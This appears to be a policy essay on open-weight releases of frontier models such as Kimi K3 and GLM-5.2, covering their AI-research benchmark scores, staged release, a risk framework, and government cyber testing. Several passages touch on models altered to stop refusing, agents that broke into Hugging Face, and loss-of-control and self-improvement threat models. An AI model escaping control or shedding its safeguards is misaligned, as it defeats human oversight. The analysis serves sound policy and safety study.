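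So a release makes the file available to everyone, but most uses of it are open to fewer people. The number of people who can use it falls with each row of the table, and frontier AI research belongs in the last row. These figures will go out of date as chips get cheaper and people find ways to compress models. Smaller models also spread further. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and a permissive licence, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. At 8 bits per weight, the precision CAISI used in its tests, it fits on six of the 141-gigabyte chips, and so on a single ordinary server.

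### How good open models are at AI research

Few independent tests measure how well open-weight models do AI research. The most relevant is PostTrainBench, which covers post-training, the phase that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets one chip and ten hours to improve a small model with 1 to 4 billion weights. The agent chooses its own data and methods without human help. The score combines results for four small models on seven tests.

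GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.8 and well ahead of GPT-5.5 in the benchmark organisers' results. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it led all models on the test at the time. Moonshot itself ran the test on K3 and two newer closed models.

| Model | Weights | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41.4 | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 36.6 | Moonshot |
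| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 34.6 | Moonshot |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 34.3 | Benchmark's organisers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 34.1 | Benchmark's organisers |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.4 | Benchmark's organisers |

The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because Moonshot used a different chip from the organisers and had an interest in the result. But the organisers' figures alone show that by mid-2026 a freely available model could do this kind of work about as well as a strong closed one. GLM-5.2 did so with about a quarter as many weights as K3, so a model's hardware needs are a poor guide to its research ability.

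The test, introduced in *PostTrainBench*, covers a narrow part of AI research. Agents try to raise a small model's score on a particular benchmark, which gives them a clear target and quick feedback. Researchers at a leading company also decide which questions are worth asking and run experiments that use thousands of chips for weeks. An agent that does well on the test may be much less help with that work.

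Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimization, which means rewriting the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. Faster kernels let a laboratory get more training out of the same hardware. This is a company's claim about its own product, but it describes an open model helping to build itself, and the version released to the public is better than the one that did the optimization.

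In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He thought Moonshot had come closer to them in post-training than in the earlier and more expensive phase of training. He also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice, which is another reason to read the table cautiously.

### Alexander's case for waiting

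In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander made a case for tolerating open weights. He describes himself as neutral about them. He suspects that open release of the strongest models won't last, but he would rather let events show this than spend political effort on a ban now.

Part of his argument is that people who receive a model's weights today "can use it but not improve upon it", because modern AI depends on huge training runs. In 2016, by contrast, he and others expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with the algorithm could have been "their own frontier lab". They therefore objected to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work.

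He also relies on the closed companies' lead, which he estimates at about six months and expects to last. If their models are safe and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, the safe models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare. For misuse by criminals, he expects small disasters to come before large ones, because an AI that makes bioterrorism twice as effective will come before one that makes it a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments would react strongly to the first deaths. He concedes that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning, because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast.

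A model that can do AI research weakens the claim that recipients can't improve on what they get. A group that has a strong model's weights but isn't a frontier laboratory mainly lacks skilled researchers and hardware, and a research model can make up for some of the missing researchers. 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights along with a technical report on the training methods, software for spreading a large model over many chips, faster code for part of the model's design, and a system of sandboxes for training agents. Google expects weights to be worth less without the workflows around them, but Moonshot released some of its workflow too.

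Recipients with modest hardware can already improve small models. Each PostTrainBench trial uses one chip for ten hours, so a university that can run K3 could also use it to do many experiments of that size. Some of the resulting methods might work on larger models, though many would not.

A good part of Alexander's claim still holds at the frontier because training there requires so much hardware. A group with 64 chips has 156 times fewer than the 10,000 in the example above. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods made its use of computing power about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. The small group would need between five and six further compounding gains of that size before it could train a model like K3 in two months, and by then the leading models would have improved. A company with 4,000 chips would need only one. A research-capable release therefore matters most to organisations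 that already have a lot of hardware but fall somewhat short of the leaders.

The six-month lead is a weaker reassurance. It assumes that the closed models are safe enough to be trusted with the warning, and Alexander himself writes that nobody yet knows how to make them so. Mowshowitz adds that the months "are denser now", because AI improves more in each. A state that steals the newest closed model also has no lag at all. Alexander's argument for tolerating open weights therefore depends on the closed companies' security.

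Alexander's argument about early warnings does not apply well to AI research. A hospital notices when criminals shut down its computers, but a laboratory could use a model to speed up its experiments without anyone outside noticing. He supports acting in advance when waiting for the first disaster would be too late, and his example is takeover by a superintelligent AI. Private research that leads to such a system seems to belong in the same category.

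A state with large data centres and its own AI laboratories gains much the same from downloading a model as from stealing the same model. The two routes differ mainly in who else gets it. A release also reaches companies a few steps behind the leaders, governments without good spies, universities, start-ups and, through hosting companies, people with almost no hardware. Most of them can't do frontier research with K3, but those with several thousand chips might, and they are the recipients that a policy on research models should count.

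### How Z.ai staged GLM-5.3

Z.ai cited the risk of misuse and released GLM-5.3 in stages, which Tse and colleagues describe. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through its hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

K3 also spent eleven days as a hosted service before its weights came out, so the two releases look more alike than the labels "full" and "staged" suggest. But Moonshot announced the date for the weights when it launched the model, and used the interval to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers. Z.ai made the last step depend on its evaluations, so it could have stopped without breaking a public promise if the tests had gone badly.

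*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had argued a year earlier that how openly each model is released should depend on its demonstrated safety. It also identified the main weakness of leaving this decision to companies: one developer can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A staged release by Z.ai achieves little if Moonshot immediately publishes a similar model.

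Staging delays a release but doesn't make it any less permanent. Defenders against hacking can use the delay to fix software. For AI research, the delay mainly lets the developer find out how much the model helps before deciding whether to release the weights, but Z.ai's partners were security specialists.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Z.ai and Concordia AI published the risk framework in which Tse and colleagues describe this release in November 2026. It covers open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier. They sort the people who might use such a model into four classes:

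- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single server and use public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have skills, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's.

One release exposes the model to all four classes at once. The classes also help one another, since ordinary users can run versions that a professional team has stripped of safeguards. This happens often with small models. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the word "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop refusing requests. Neither an ordinary user nor a skilled developer with a single server of eight 141-gigabyte chips could run an altered K3, so they would have to find a host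 willing to offer it. Tse and colleagues accept that the hardware requirement for the largest models concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced groups.

Concentration among well-resourced groups is less reassuring for AI research than for other dangers, because those groups are the ones that could use a research model to build a stronger one.

The framework sets lower thresholds for open models because their developers can't monitor users or cut them off. Tse and colleagues weigh where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it can do against society's capacity to withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together outpace that capacity. They don't say how much lower the threshold for an open model should be, and they recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They also allow that thresholds could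 rise if the people who use open models get better at finding and countering threats.

Their examples of society's defences are teaching people to recognise misinformation, improving computer security, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of these would slow a laboratory that uses a public model to build a better one. By the framework's logic, a society can safely absorb very little of an ability it has no defence against, so the threshold for AI research should be especially low.

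The developer then puts the model into one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights, with documentation and monitoring through feedback |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Stages or restricts the release, or hosts the model while it considers publication |
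| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for hacking or biological threats | Suspends the release |

The green condition is rightly strict, requiring the developer to judge the worst version of the model that others could make. The yellow zone is harder to apply to a staged release that ends in public weights, because the vetting and controlled access that make the risk tolerable in the early stages no longer apply once the weights are public. By then, something must have moved the model into the green zone, such as reassuring test results or better defences outside the company. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the measures until the risk is acceptable, but set no specific test for the final step. For a research model, it would be fair to require that the developer has measured the speed-up and found it small compared with what existing public models provide.

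If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the only response available under the framework is to call on others to act, for example by asking hosting platforms to restrict the model.

### Whether release makes loss of control worse

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks for now, but promise to add it if evidence appears that open release makes it worse.

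Their position has some merit. Publishing a model doesn't change how it behaves, and the systems most likely to escape control may be the strongest ones, which companies don't release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's closed models. Outside researchers can also study an open model for signs of deception in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow.

The reasoning in the large closed developers' policies supports the opposite conclusion. Google argues for strict security because of what anyone with unrestricted access to a research model could build, and OpenAI treats self-improvement as a way humans could lose control of AI. Neither company writes that open release in particular increases the danger, but their reasoning implies it fairly directly. If faster research can produce systems that people can't control, then giving a research model to many laboratories means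 more attempts to build such systems, including by groups that take few precautions.

Open release also removes a way of recovering, because nobody could contain every copy of a published model as OpenAI contained its own agents. Alexander, who is far from hostile to open weights, writes that developers of open-weight models can't permanently align them against loss of control, because anyone can download and retrain them.

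This argument isn't backed by measurements, so it doesn't meet the standard that Tse and colleagues set. But that standard is hard to meet before something has gone wrong. No public model is yet capable enough to test the worry properly. Tse and colleagues also explain that developers can't see what people do with published weights, so much of the relevant evidence would never reach them. The lack of evidence is therefore a poor reason to leave out a risk that, if real, could not be undone.

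The omission is also only partial. For its red zone, the framework borrows the red lines of a general framework for frontier models, including one for loss of control, so a model that crossed that line would still be too dangerous to release. But the framework doesn't explain how publication adds to this danger, so it gives no reason to set a lower threshold for open models, as Tse and colleagues do for misuse. Z.ai built its reputation on open models and would face tighter limits on its own releases if the framework included the added risk. This makes an outside review of the decision more important, though it doesn't show that the decision was self-serving.

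### What governments could do with the notice

The US and UK governments learned of K3 when the public did, eleven days before its weights were released. On 23 July, four days before the release, their testing centres published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their tests, K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the best closed models. It never achieved full control of a target program in 41 exploit tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks.

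Such tests have become routine. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the month of its release in 2025, and GLM-5.2 the following summer. The tests let the agencies tell companies roughly what capabilities attackers now have and track how fast Chinese developers are catching up.

Washington knew about K3 but could not stop it. A month earlier, the American government had forced the abrupt withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. It could do that because Anthropic is an American company that runs its models on servers it controls. Moonshot is in Beijing, and after 27 July even Moonshot could not have withdrawn K3. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories that month, which might discourage later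 releases but would not remove existing copies of K3.

The Chinese government could have prevented the release, but it encouraged open models instead. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that in the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that the future of Chinese AI lay in open source and global diffusion. Interconnects knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior leader, and thinks that Chinese laboratories first published their models for practical reasons, to gain users and attention. The Beijing Municipal Government publicised K3 on its website in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*.

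Chinese officials have also asked for some restraint. The national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, updated its AI safety framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on rules for disclosing risks, name prohibited uses, and tell users what security duties come with a downloaded model. These recommendations cover conduct after release and leave the decision to publish with the company.

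A secret theft would have left governments knowing less, but how much less depends on the model. If a spy agency steals a model that is already on sale, other governments can still use the hosted service to test what the model can do, but they don't know who else now holds it without restrictions. If the agency steals an unreleased research model, other governments don't know what it can do or who has taken it.

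Governments have so far used the notice mainly to measure hacking ability. The joint assessment of K3 did not test AI research, and the closest CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came was testing software engineering. Because the weights of both models are public, either government could measure how much they speed up a laboratory's work without asking Moonshot or Z.ai for permission.
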